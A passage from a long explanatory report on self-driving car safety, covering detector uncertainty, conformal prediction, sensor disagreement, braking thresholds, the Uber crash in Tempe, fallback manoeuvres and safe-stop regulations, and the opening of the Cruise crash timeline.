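| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.11% | 2% | 2% |
| Flagging points with no high class score | 0.95% | 26% | 1% |
| Ensemble | 5.17% | 17% | 8% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 61.31% | 26% | 40% |

The new method reduces false alarms far more than it reduces misses. It finds about the same share of objects as flagging points without a high class score, and misses about three in four. An object counts as found only if its outline is accurate enough, so the software may have partly detected some of the missed objects. Lowering the threshold until the method catches 95% of the unfamiliar points would also flag 3.3% of the ordinary ones, or about 3,300 in a scan of 100,000 points. A car can't brake for all of those, so engineers need further rules for which clusters of points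 matter.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction uses a detector's past errors to calculate a range that has a stated chance of containing the true value. It works with any detector design. Suppose engineers want a 90% range for the positions of pedestrians. They run the finished detector on 999 pedestrians whose positions they know, sort the errors by size, and find that the 900th smallest is 0.8 metres. On the road, the car treats each pedestrian as if they could be anywhere within 0.8 metres of the estimated position.

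If the next pedestrian is like the other 999, the error for that pedestrian is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. For *n* examples and a permitted error rate *α*, engineers choose the error whose rank is *(n + 1)(1 − α)*, rounded up. A box has four edges, so they allow each edge an error rate of 2.5% to keep the total within 10%.

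The basic method gives every pedestrian the same range, whether near or far. Ries and colleagues divided each error by the detector's noise estimate before ranking the errors, which makes the ranges narrower for easy objects and wider for difficult ones. In tests on three sets of driving images, the adjusted ranges overlapped the true boxes up to 19% better and were no less likely to contain them.

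The guarantee is an average over all conditions. If 90% of pedestrians appear by day and the range contains 95% of them, it can contain only 45% of those who appear at night and still reach 90% overall. The guarantee also requires the new cases to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probabilities. Driving into fog breaks this condition, and the fog may last for hours. And if the range describes the position of a detected pedestrian, the guarantee does not cover pedestrians the detector missed.

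A related method, conformal risk control, accounts for missed objects. Engineers choose the highest confidence threshold that keeps the average share of missed objects within a set limit, with a small correction for the number of calibration images. With a limit of 20% and 99 images, the correction lowers the share the detector may miss in calibration to 19.2%. Taylor and colleagues tested the method with a 20% limit, which is far too high for a real car but useful for research.

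| Calibration | Test conditions | Share missed | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all weather | Fog | 25% | not stated |
| Separate threshold for each kind of weather | Fog, rain, sand and snow | 19% | 1.6 to 6.2 |
| Clear days only | Night | 28% to 36% | not stated |
| Separate threshold for each night condition | Night | within 20% | 43 to 117 |

The guarantee failed when conditions changed, and the researchers could restore it by recalibrating. But at night, recalibrating led to as many as 117 false alarms in a single image, which would make the detector useless for braking. The car also has to determine which conditions it is in, and Taylor and colleagues could not reliably identify fog from the camera alone.

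*Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) reports better results for predicting where people and vehicles will move. In five pedestrian scenes, each left out of training in turn, the ranges contained 90.9% of the true paths on average, against a target of 90%. However, the researchers had calibrated the ranges on half of each new scene, which largely restores the similarity between calibration and test data that the guarantee needs. A fleet could do this in a new district only after driving there for a while. When the researchers calibrated on slow vehicles and tested on fast ones, the ranges were wider than necessary and contained 99.8% of the paths, because fast vehicles moved more predictably. Calibrating on fast vehicles and testing on slow ones could make the ranges too narrow.

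### Disagreement between sensors and over time

If the lidar detects an object 30 metres ahead and the camera doesn't, at least one of them is wrong, even if both pass their self-checks. A second sensor also reduces misses, but fog can blind both at once, as in the earlier example of duplicate systems, and so can dirt on a shared housing. If each sensor misses a share *m* of objects, and a fraction *c* of those misses have a common cause, then

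*share missed by both = cm + [(1 − c)m]²*

The table assumes that each sensor misses one object in 1,000.

| Misses with a common cause | Objects missed by both, per million |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 5% | 51 |
| 20% | 201 |

If only 5% of misses share a cause, the pair fails about 50 times as often as it would if all misses were independent. A third sensor with the same weakness would only reduce the 51 misses to 50. A radar would help much more, because fog hardly affects it. The common cause can also be in the software. If one neural network processes the data from both sensors and has never learned to recognise a person carrying a mattress, two good measurements of that person won't help.

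If 5% of each sensor's misses have a cause that affects both sensors, the two disagree about nearly 1,900 objects in a million. Comparing them therefore reveals 97% of the cases in which at least one sensor misses an object. In the other 3%, both miss it and the comparison shows no disagreement. Engineers must also choose how the car responds when the sensors disagree. If it responds whenever either sensor reports an object, it also responds to every false detection. If it responds only when both report one, it has fewer false alarms but ignores about 1,950 real objects in a million, nearly twice as many as with one sensor.

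Software can also check whether its detections are consistent over time, since a pedestrian doesn't vanish between two images and a van doesn't turn into a bicycle. If an object keeps changing class, the software probably doesn't recognise it, and the car should treat that as a warning. Successive images are nearly identical, so whatever hides a pedestrian in one will probably hide them in the next. A detector that misses a pedestrian in 10% of images will therefore probably miss the same person three times in a row more often than the 1 time in 1,000 expected if the misses were independent. Checks over time catch brief errors, but not an armchair that the software labels as road in every scan.

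### When the car should brake

At best, these methods give the car a well-calibrated probability, *p*, that an obstacle in its path is real. Let *C_f* be the cost of a needless stop and *C_h* the cost of a collision, and suppose that braking always prevents the collision. The expected cost of braking is *(1 − p)C_f*, and the expected cost of driving on is *pC_h*. Braking is cheaper when *pC_h* is greater than *(1 − p)C_f*, which means that *p* must exceed

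*p\* = C_f ÷ (C_f + C_h)*

Taylor and colleagues use the same rule to decide which detections to keep.

A needless stop can also cause harm. Suppose 2% of needless stops lead to a rear-end collision, as in the earlier example of false braking, and a rear-end collision does a twentieth as much harm as hitting a pedestrian. A needless stop then does, on average, a thousandth as much harm as hitting a pedestrian, so the car should brake whenever *p* exceeds 0.1%. Just above this threshold, 999 out of 1,000 stops are needless.

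Suppose a fleet meets 100 real obstacles in 10 million miles, and 100,000 harmless things that look like obstacles, such as steam and plastic bags. The table compares two thresholds by the total harm from each, measured in needless stops.

| Threshold | Collisions | Needless stops | Miles per needless stop | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| 10% | 40 | 200 | 50,000 | 40,200 |

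The higher threshold costs nearly four times as much, but it will look better in a short trial. Over 100,000 miles, engineers would see about 100 needless stops with the lower threshold and two with the higher one. The higher threshold would cause 0.4 collisions on average, so about two thirds of these trials would have none. Passengers complain every week about sudden braking, but nobody sees the collisions it prevents. Designers are therefore under pressure to raise the threshold, or to make the car wait for more evidence before it brakes.

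### The crash in Tempe

In March 2018, a test vehicle belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash second by second in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour on a lit road at night, with an operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The woman, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing.

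| Seconds before impact | Class the software assigned | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
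| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the SUV's path |

The sensors detected the woman when she was about 350 feet away, in time for the SUV to stop. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, which together showed her walking steadily across the road, and treated her as a new object. It assumed that unknown objects were stationary and that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane.

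Uber's software could predict that someone would cross the road outside a crosswalk only if it had consistently tracked them as a pedestrian. This weakness was foreseeable. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and their operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman. By 1.2 seconds, this was no longer possible, and avoiding her required emergency braking. Uber defined an emergency as one that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took control. Uber told investigators that it added this delay because false alarms could cause needless extreme manoeuvres.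 The software did not warn the operator when the delay began.

After the delay, Uber's design allowed the car to brake hard only if doing so would prevent the collision, not to make an unavoidable collision less severe. The software calculated that it could no longer prevent the collision, so 0.2 seconds before impact it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The SUV hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

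When the delay began, the SUV was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Immediate braking within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 miles per hour, because the braking force would still have been building up. Under the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, which lets braking build up four times as fast, the impact speed would have been about 23 miles per hour. The one-second delay therefore mattered, but the loss of the motion history mattered more, because it used up more than four seconds in which ordinary braking would have been enough to avoid the collision.

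The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB judged that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, and named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one about five months before the crash. People are bad at watching a system that seldom fails, so the operator was a weak safeguard for software that depended on her in every emergency.

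The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals. The brake controller also couldn't choose between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system switched on. The SUV avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed perfect sensors. However, when the British organisation Thatcham Research recreated the crash on a track with a dummy and the same model of car, the car also avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

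After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies so that both systems could stay on. It also changed its software to keep an object's motion history when the object was reclassified, to allow for people crossing anywhere, and to remove the delay. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not caused more hard braking since then. But it was testing at up to 25 miles per hour on a one-mile loop, so this is weak evidence about how often the cars would brake needlessly at 45 miles per hour.

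### Slowing down before stopping

In Tempe, the software did not slow the car for the uncertain object until a collision was almost certain, and by then only hard braking could help. A planner can respond earlier if it receives the uncertainty along with the list of objects. Regulators have begun to discuss this approach. WP.29 Regulatory Project, a list of UN working papers, includes March 2026 submissions from China on measuring the uncertainty of object detectors and carrying uncertainty from prediction into planning.

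Gentle responses are worthwhile at much lower probabilities than hard braking. If slowing down slightly costs *c* when there is no obstacle and prevents a fraction *e* of the harm when there is one, the threshold becomes

*p = c ÷ (c + eC_h)*

Suppose slowing down is a fiftieth as bad as a needless hard stop and prevents half the harm. The threshold then falls from 0.1% to 0.004%. In the Tempe crash, slowing down was justified as soon as the software started switching between "vehicle" and "unknown object". If the SUV had braked at a gentle 2 metres per second squared from 3.9 seconds before the impact, it would have reached the crossing point about a second later, at about 23 miles per hour. That would have given the woman another second to walk clear and the car more time to brake harder.

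The planner can also consider several classes for the same object, such as a vehicle that continues along its lane and a person who walks across it, and look for a path that is safe for both. It can't allow for every unlikely possibility, because the car would hardly move. If the 90% range for a pedestrian's position grows from 0.3 to 0.8 metres, the car can pass half a metre further away. If there is no room for that on a narrow street, it has to pass more slowly instead.

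In fog, the car can limit its speed so that it can always stop within the distance at which it reliably detects a pedestrian. If that distance is *d*, the car takes a time *t* to start braking and it brakes at *b*, the highest safe speed is

*v = √(b²t² + 2bd) − bt*

A car that detects obstacles 25 metres away can drive at up to about 33 miles per hour and still stop in time, assuming the half-second delay and the braking of 6 metres per second squared from the first street scene. If it detects them only 12 metres away, the limit is about 21 miles per hour. The car could estimate its detection distance from how far away it first detects signs and buildings on its map, though a pedestrian in dark clothing is harder to detect than a building. If the fog reduces the distance to 2 metres, the limit is about 6 miles per hour, and the car should look for a place to stop.

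## How a car brings itself to a safe stop

A car that can detect obstacles only 2 metres ahead in fog has to abandon the trip and find a place to stop using the same poor sensor data. Engineers use the term fallback for what the ADS or a human does when the ADS can no longer continue the trip as intended. At level 3, the ADS first prompts a human to take over, while at level 4 it has to handle the fallback without human help. It performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which stops the vehicle in a minimal risk condition, a stable state that lowers the risk of a crash.

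The best way to stop depends on the road and the fault. FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, gives two examples. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might steer onto the hard shoulder and brake gently. A slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might halt at once. The shuttle can't detect who is in front of it, and a sudden stop at low speed endangers few people behind it.

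### Minimal, mitigated or merely attainable

UN Regulation 185 calls the end state a "mitigated" risk condition. A late amendment replaced a leftover "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. Its summary gives no reason for the new word, but plausibly "minimal" suggests a very low risk, whereas a car stopped in a motorway lane has only avoided something worse. In 2020, a UN working group had chosen "minimal" over "minimum" because the manoeuvre depends on road conditions and the best solution available (GlobalAutoRegs' *FRAV status report* (2020)).

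The World Forum approved the regulation's text in June 2026, but the regulation is not yet final. Member countries have six months from 30 July to object (United Nations, 2026), and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

A new word doesn't specify how good the stop has to be. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) proposes splitting the term in two. The "expected" condition is the stop that a fully working ADS could make in this vehicle on this road. The "attainable" condition is the best stop that the actual ADS can make, given its faults. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver could reach the shoulder, so a stop in the lane meets both definitions. If a collision with a deer destroys critical sensors, the car may be unable to tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. A stop in the lane may then be the best possible, but the ADS has still failed,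 because a working one would have reached the shoulder.

Without this distinction, a car that can only stop in its lane would always meet its own standard. Any car that reliably stopped somewhere would count as level 4, and level 3 would disappear as a category. But the proposal requires separating the ADS from the rest of the vehicle, which is difficult for parts such as the brake actuators.

Regulators differ on how much to prescribe about where a car stops. Under proposed guidance for the UN rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a car should stop fully with its parking brake on, but it can do so in various places, such as in its lane, on the shoulder, beyond the next exit or in the nearest parking space. China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, ranks the stopping places. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a level 4 car must stop in a safe area, at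 the roadside or in its current lane, depending on how severe the failure is. A level 3 car must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, and may stop in its lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

Not specifying where a car must stop also affects what regulators learn. SAE pointed out in April 2026 that the draft UN rules don't require a manufacturer to report when a car reaches a mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). Many of a company's cars could therefore stop in fast lanes without the company having any failed fallbacks to report.

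### From slowing down to braking straight ahead

A car can respond in several ways before making the worst kind of stop. Each response in the table needs less working equipment than the one above it.

| Response | What the car needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | All its main functions | Thin fog shortens the view |
| Restrict the route | Enough sensors for easier roads | A long-range radar fails, so the car keeps off motorways |
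| Pull over | Steering, brakes, and sensors facing forward, sideways and backward | The main power supply fails and the backup takes over |
| Stop in lane | Steering, brakes and a way to follow the lane | The side-facing sensors fail |
| Brake straight ahead | Brakes | The steering fails |

For the second response, Kröger and Brettin cite two proposals for adjusting the ODD while the car is driving. One restricts the ODD when the car loses a capability. The other defines small special-purpose ODDs for infrequent conditions, such as one for freezing weather that requires the car to drive more slowly. In either case the car may finish its trip, but with less safety margin if something else fails.

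ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), numbered ISO 23793-1, classifies the manoeuvres that end in a stop. Type 1 is a straight stop and type 2 is an in-lane stop, in which the car keeps following its lane while it brakes. The standard sets minimum requirements and test procedures for both. Type 3, the road shoulder stop, has its own part, ISO 23793-2, a project that began in August 2024 and that Kröger and Brettin still describe as a draft. Manufacturers currently have a finished international standard only for the two simpler manoeuvres, although the shoulder stop is the most useful of the three on a fast road. The contents list of part 1 also includes a clause on switching between types during the manoeuvre (ISO). A car needs to do this if it starts towards the shoulder and then loses the sensors that face that way.

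UN Regulation 157, which covers level 3 automated lane keeping, adds a period for the driver to take over. The car requests the handover and keeps driving. If the driver doesn't respond, the car may start the manoeuvre no earlier than 10 seconds after the request, unless a severe failure makes waiting dangerous. It then slows down at a target rate of no more than 4 metres per second squared, though it may briefly brake harder to alert the driver or because of a severe failure. At the maximum speed of 130 kilometres per hour, the car covers 361 metres during the 10 seconds and another 163 metres while braking at the full target rate. The ADS therefore has to drive safely for about half a kilometre after it detects that it can't continue.

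The deceleration limit protects the people behind. Suppose a driver is following at the same speed, takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the car in front brakes at 4, the driver needs a gap of about 14 metres to avoid hitting it. If it brakes at 8, the driver needs 81 metres, which is more than the distance covered in two seconds. The drawback of gentle braking is that the car spends longer moving with equipment that can't be fully trusted. A May 2026 proposal for a related UN regulation also uses 4 metres per second squared in an entry on fallback (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)).

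### Driving no faster than the view allows

The speed limits in the fog example come from the sight-distance rule, which keeps the car's stopping distance within its clear view, *d*. For a speed *v*, a delay *t* and a deceleration *a*, the rule is

*vt + v² ÷ 2a ≤ d*

That example used firm braking of 6 metres per second squared, but a car that plans to brake at only 4 keeps some braking in reserve. With a delay of half a second and a view of 60 metres, it can drive at 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour), because it covers 10 metres before it brakes and 50 metres while braking. With a view of 30 metres, it can drive at about 13.6 metres per second (30 miles per hour). Halving the view reduces the speed by only about a third, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

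The assumptions matter almost as much as the view. The table gives the highest safe speed in metres per second.

| Clear view | Half-second delay, normal grip | One-second delay, normal grip | Half-second delay, slippery road (2 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 20.0 | 18.3 | 14.5 |
| 30 m | 13.6 | 12.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 m | 7.2 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Rain often shortens the view and reduces grip at the same time. Suppose the view drops from 60 metres to 30 and the road goes from good grip to slippery. A car that allows only for the shorter view will drive at 13.6 metres per second when it should drive at 10.

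The view can also shrink faster than the car can slow down. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second enters a bank of fog that cuts its view from 60 to 30 metres. It needs about 2.1 seconds and 37 metres to slow to a speed from which it can stop within 30 metres. If a stationary car appears 30 metres ahead just as the car enters the fog, gentle braking leads to an impact at 15.5 metres per second (35 miles per hour), and braking at 8 metres per second squared reduces the impact speed to 8.9 metres per second. The car therefore has to slow down before it enters the fog, so it must either detect the fog from outside or get a warning from other cars in the fleet.

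The rule works only if nothing moves into the clear distance. On a narrow lane where an oncoming car may appear, both vehicles have to stop in the space between them, so each has only half the visible distance in which to stop. With a 60-metre view, the maximum speed then falls from 20 to 13.6 metres per second. A pedestrian hidden behind a van is a harder case, because the road in front of the car is clear until the person steps out. A careful planner treats the edge of the van as the limit of its view on that side.

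European rules for automated valet parking contain a version of this requirement. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), the car may drive at no more than 30 kilometres per hour, must keep a safe distance from people and objects, and must adjust its speed in anticipation. The manufacturer specifies the safety distance and the "smallest relevant object", which is the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. This definition is risky because, if the sensors can't detect a toddler sitting on the ground, a regulator has to notice that the manufacturer's smallest object is too big.

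### What has to keep working

Many machines are fail-safe, meaning that a failure puts them into a harmless state. If a train loses pressure in its brake pipe, the brakes come on. A moving car has no such state, because switching it off leaves it rolling without anyone to steer. A driverless car therefore has to be fail-operational, meaning that enough of its functions keep working after a failure to complete a controlled stop.

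In *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, an industry group, said that a car must keep enough sensing, steering and braking for a controlled stop at every point in its operational design domain, including during the fallback itself. If the car can travel at 120 kilometres per hour, it must have enough power left to brake from that speed, and it must then stay still without relying on power. At a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, that stop takes 8.3 seconds. Reaching a shoulder takes longer, and in stop-and-go traffic the reserve battery may run out before the car gets there.

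Engineers usually give the car a backup power supply, braking circuit and steering motor. A backup can fail unnoticed, because the car doesn't normally use it, and so be unavailable when the main part fails. Suppose the main power supply fails once in 10,000 hours and the backup once in 50,000. If a mechanic checks the backup every 2,000 hours, a failed backup stays broken for an average of 1,000 hours before the mechanic finds it. The backup is therefore broken 2% of the time, and the car loses all power once in 500,000 hours. If the car instead tests the backup at the start of every 10-hour day, it loses all power once in 100 million hours, which is 1/200 as often.

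That calculation also assumes the two supplies fail independently. Kröger and Brettin cite experience from nuclear power stations, where adding more identical safety systems did not achieve extremely low failure rates. The operators needed systems that differed from each other, such as emergency diesel generators of different designs. In a car, two identical power controllers could have the same software fault and shut down together.

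Losing steering is especially serious because few roads are straight. A car that brakes from 20 metres per second at 4 metres per second squared needs 50 metres to stop. If it travels straight while the road bends with a radius of 250 metres, it ends up 5 metres to one side (the square of the stopping distance divided by twice the radius), which puts it in the next lane or off the road. Braking twice as hard reduces this to about 1.3 metres but gives drivers behind less time to react. Stopping in a straight line is therefore reasonable only on a straight road or at low speed.

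The car needs fewer sensors for a stop than for a trip. For an in-lane stop, it mainly has to detect what is in front of it and follow the lane. For a shoulder stop, it also has to know what is beside and behind it. A car that loses all its cameras, radar and lidar still has its last good picture of the road, and its gyroscopes and wheel-speed sensors can track its movement for several seconds. If it was obeying the sight-distance rule, it can stop within the stretch of road it had already seen to be clear, which is another reason to follow the rule when everything works. Someone may still step into that stretch after the sensors fail.

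The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium classifies these stops by whether the automated driving system (ADS) is still in control. If several redundant sensors report conflicting information, the ADS can still command a stop in its lane, and the result counts as a minimal risk condition. If a swarm of insects blinds several sensors at once and the ADS can no longer function, the vehicle follows a "failure mitigation strategy", a stop that doesn't depend on the ADS. The two stops may look identical to a driver behind, but the distinction matters to engineers because the equipment that performs the second kind has to work when the ADS doesn't.

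### A monitor that can overrule the planner

The planner is the part most likely to produce a dangerous command while every component passes its self-check. Many engineers therefore add a monitor, a simpler program that checks each planned movement before the car carries it out. It might check whether the car could still stop within the distance it can see clearly, or whether the path keeps the minimum distance given by the RSS formula. Because the monitor only has to recognise a bad path rather than find a good one, it can be small enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods.

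In a common design, the planner sends two paths in every cycle, one that continues the trip and one that ends in a stop. The controller that operates the brakes and steering stores the stopping path. If the monitor rejects the planner's next message, or no message arrives within a fraction of a second, the controller follows the stored path, so the car can stop even if the planning software has failed. The stored path becomes outdated within seconds as other road users move, so the monitor must be able to make the car brake harder along it.

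A monitor reduces risk only if it rarely intervenes needlessly. Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous movement once in 10,000 hours, and one in ten of these would cause a crash. Without a monitor, these movements cause a crash once in 100,000 hours. A monitor that catches 99% of them reduces that to once in 10 million hours. But if the monitor also stops the car needlessly once an hour, and one in 10,000 needless stops causes a crash, these stops alone cause a crash every 10,000 hours, ten times as often as with no monitor. If it stops the car needlessly only once in 1,000 hours, the two kinds of crash together occur about once in 5 million hours.

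The 99% figure also depends on the monitor not making the same mistakes as the planner. If both use the same list of objects and a pedestrian is missing from it, the monitor will approve a path through that person. An independent monitor needs its own computer and power, and at least some sensor data that the main perception software hasn't processed. It could check raw lidar and radar measurements for anything solid in the path without trying to classify it. That check would catch the armchair labelled as road, but steam and spray could also trigger it.

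The car also needs a rule, set in advance, for which command to follow when its systems conflict. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking partly because the brake controller couldn't choose between conflicting commands. The simplest rule is to follow whichever system brakes harder. This works in most places but could stop a car on a railway crossing, so a monitor that can only brake needs a map of places where it should not stop the car.

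### The lane or the shoulder

Suppose a car on a motorway loses some of its sensors. It can stop in its lane at once, or drive for another 20 seconds to the shoulder with the sensors it has left. Let *L* be the risk for each minute stopped in the lane, *S* the risk for each minute stopped on the shoulder, *T* the number of minutes before someone moves the car, and *q* the risk for each second of driving on degraded sensors. If the braking itself is equally risky in both cases, the shoulder is safer when

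*20q < (L − S) × T*

The following numbers are invented to show how a car could choose between stopping in its lane and driving to the shoulder. The risk that somebody is seriously injured is 1 in 10,000 per minute while the car is stopped in the lane, 1 in 200,000 per minute while it is stopped on the shoulder, and 1 in 100,000 per second while it drives on degraded sensors. The drive to the shoulder takes 20 seconds, and help arrives after a 20-minute wait in either place. Stopping in the lane has a total risk of 0.2%. Stopping on the shoulder has a total risk of 0.03%, of which 0.02% comes from the drive and 0.01% from the wait, so the car should drive to the shoulder.

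| What changes | Risk of stopping in lane | Risk of driving to the shoulder | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2% | 0.03% | Shoulder |
| The degraded sensors are 20 times as dangerous | 0.2% | 0.41% | Lane |
| The car can move again after one minute | 0.01% | 0.0205% | Lane |
| The road is a quiet street, with stopping 100 times safer in the lane and 50 times safer at the kerb | 0.002% | 0.0202% | Lane |

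In the motorway example, the answer changes if driving on the degraded sensors is about ten times as dangerous as assumed, or if the wait is shorter than about two minutes. The kind of sensor lost matters more than the number. A car that has lost one of three forward cameras may be only slightly more dangerous for 20 seconds, but a car that can't detect traffic in the lane it has to cross could easily be 20 times as dangerous.

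The car can give up on reaching the shoulder before the 20 seconds are over. If there is a 10% chance that the remaining sensors fail halfway and force the car to stop in its lane, the expected risk of trying for the shoulder rises from 0.03% to about 0.05%, still a quarter of the risk of stopping at once. But a car that stops in the middle of a lane change may block two lanes, so it should give up only before it starts to change lanes.

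The most important number, *q*, is the hardest for the car to estimate, because the sensors that would detect the danger are the ones that have failed. Engineers can avoid relying on a live estimate by deciding beforehand which manoeuvres the car may still make after losing each combination of sensors. For example, a car that has lost its right-side radar and lidar may not cross a lane to the right at more than walking pace. Under such rules the car will sometimes make the worse stop, but engineers can test every rule.

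A long bridge or tunnel may have no shoulder, and stopping in the lane there could be unacceptably dangerous. Kröger and Brettin suggest restricting the ODD to roads where the car can end its stopping manoeuvre at an acceptable level of risk, even if it could otherwise drive well on other roads. This would rule out some useful routes. A less strict version would require the car to check its sensors and backup power before entering such a stretch, and to take another route if either is degraded.

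### When to start the manoeuvre

ISO 23793-1 does not cover how a car detects a failure or how it decides to start the manoeuvre. ISO's explanation is that there are many cases and no general agreement in the industry on how to classify them. A car could therefore pass a test of how it stops without any evidence that it would start the manoeuvre when needed.

Under the European valet parking rules, the car must go directly to a minimal risk condition if it recognises that someone is misusing it or that it has been damaged. It may continue if it only appears to leave its ODD, for example because of a brief error in its estimated position, and then confirms that it is still inside. The damage requirement applies only to damage the car recognises, so it doesn't make the car better at noticing damage. If a passenger requests an emergency stop because of a fire or a threat of violence, the Automated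 Driving Behaviors Consortium doesn't count it as fallback, since the ADS may be working perfectly.

Ignoring brief errors reduces false alarms, but by less than it would if errors were independent. Suppose the car checks a sensor ten times a second and each check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly reporting a fault. If the car stopped at every report, it would stop needlessly 3.6 times an hour. If it waited for three reports in a row and the errors were independent, it would stop needlessly once in 28 million hours. But errors tend to persist. If each false report has a 50% chance of being followed by another, the car still stops needlessly almost once an hour. Waiting for more reports would reduce this further, but at 20 metres per second the car travels another 20 metres for each extra second it relies on a sensor that may have failed. Uber's one-second delay in Tempe is an example of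 this risk.

It is better to match the response to the strength of the evidence, as with uncertain objects. The car can slow down at the first report, start looking for a shoulder after a second of consistent reports, and stop in its lane only when it can't safely continue.

How disruptive a false alarm is also depends on what must happen before the car can drive again. According to Kröger and Brettin, ISO 23793-1 always requires a human to interact with the system first, whereas under the European regulation the car's self-checks can be enough to confirm that the cause has gone. Under the ISO rule, a fault report that lasts half a second could leave a car stopped until an operator has time to look at it. Self-checks are faster, but they can allow a car to drive back into the fog that made it stop.

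### Testing the trigger

Engineers test triggers by causing failures on purpose, a method called fault injection. On a track, they can disconnect a camera, cover a lidar, cut the main power or feed the computer a frozen image while the car is moving. They measure how long the car takes to respond, which manoeuvre it performs, how hard it brakes and where it stops. A frozen image is harder to detect than a dead camera because the data still arrive on time and look normal. Engineers should repeat each test on bends, in traffic and with a second fault during the manoeuvre.

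If a car responds correctly to all 300 randomly chosen faults of one kind, engineers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such faults. If that kind of fault occurs once in 10,000 hours, the car would then drive on without responding less than once in a million hours. Injecting faults is far more practical than waiting for them to occur naturally, but it tests only the faults that engineers thought to inject.

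Fog needs a different test because no component fails. Engineers can place dummies at known distances in natural or artificial fog and measure how far away the car detects them. They then compare this distance with the car's estimate of how far it can see. If the car estimates 60 metres but can see only 30, it will drive at 20 metres per second instead of 13.6, and it will hit a stationary object at 35 miles per hour if it brakes gently. For safety, it is more important that the estimate is rarely too long than that it is usually right.

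Kröger and Brettin looked for missed triggers on paper. In two brainstorming sessions with up to eight participants, they took five of their reasons for stopping, such as a failure of the internal power supply, and followed each through a tree of yes-or-no questions. In most cases, the car could start the manoeuvre safely and reach a stop. But in some, it would have kept driving when doing so broke traffic rules or exceeded its design limits, so they asked whether somebody outside the car needs to monitor it continuously. Five cases are too few to show how common this is, but the method needs few resources and can reveal a missing trigger before anyone builds a test for it.

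Needless stops are hard to measure on a track because ordinary clutter on real roads causes them. At one false alarm per 1,000 hours, most week-long trials would have none, but a fleet of 10,000 cars each driving 10 hours a day would have about 100 a day. Regulation 185 relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This approach works better for false alarms, which a large fleet will reveal within days, than for missed triggers, which may be rare and leave no record if the car never detects a problem.

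## When stopping causes harm

A self-driving car that has stopped can still hurt people by moving off again at the wrong moment or by blocking the road. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street while moving to a better place to stop. In December 2025, Waymo cars stalled at junctions across the same city during a power cut.

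### The Cruise crash

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody inside and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, both accelerated towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A woman stepped into the crosswalk against the signal, walked across the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled.

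Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and an engineering analysis by the consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024) merged the timelines from both in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of the point of impact |
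| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer |
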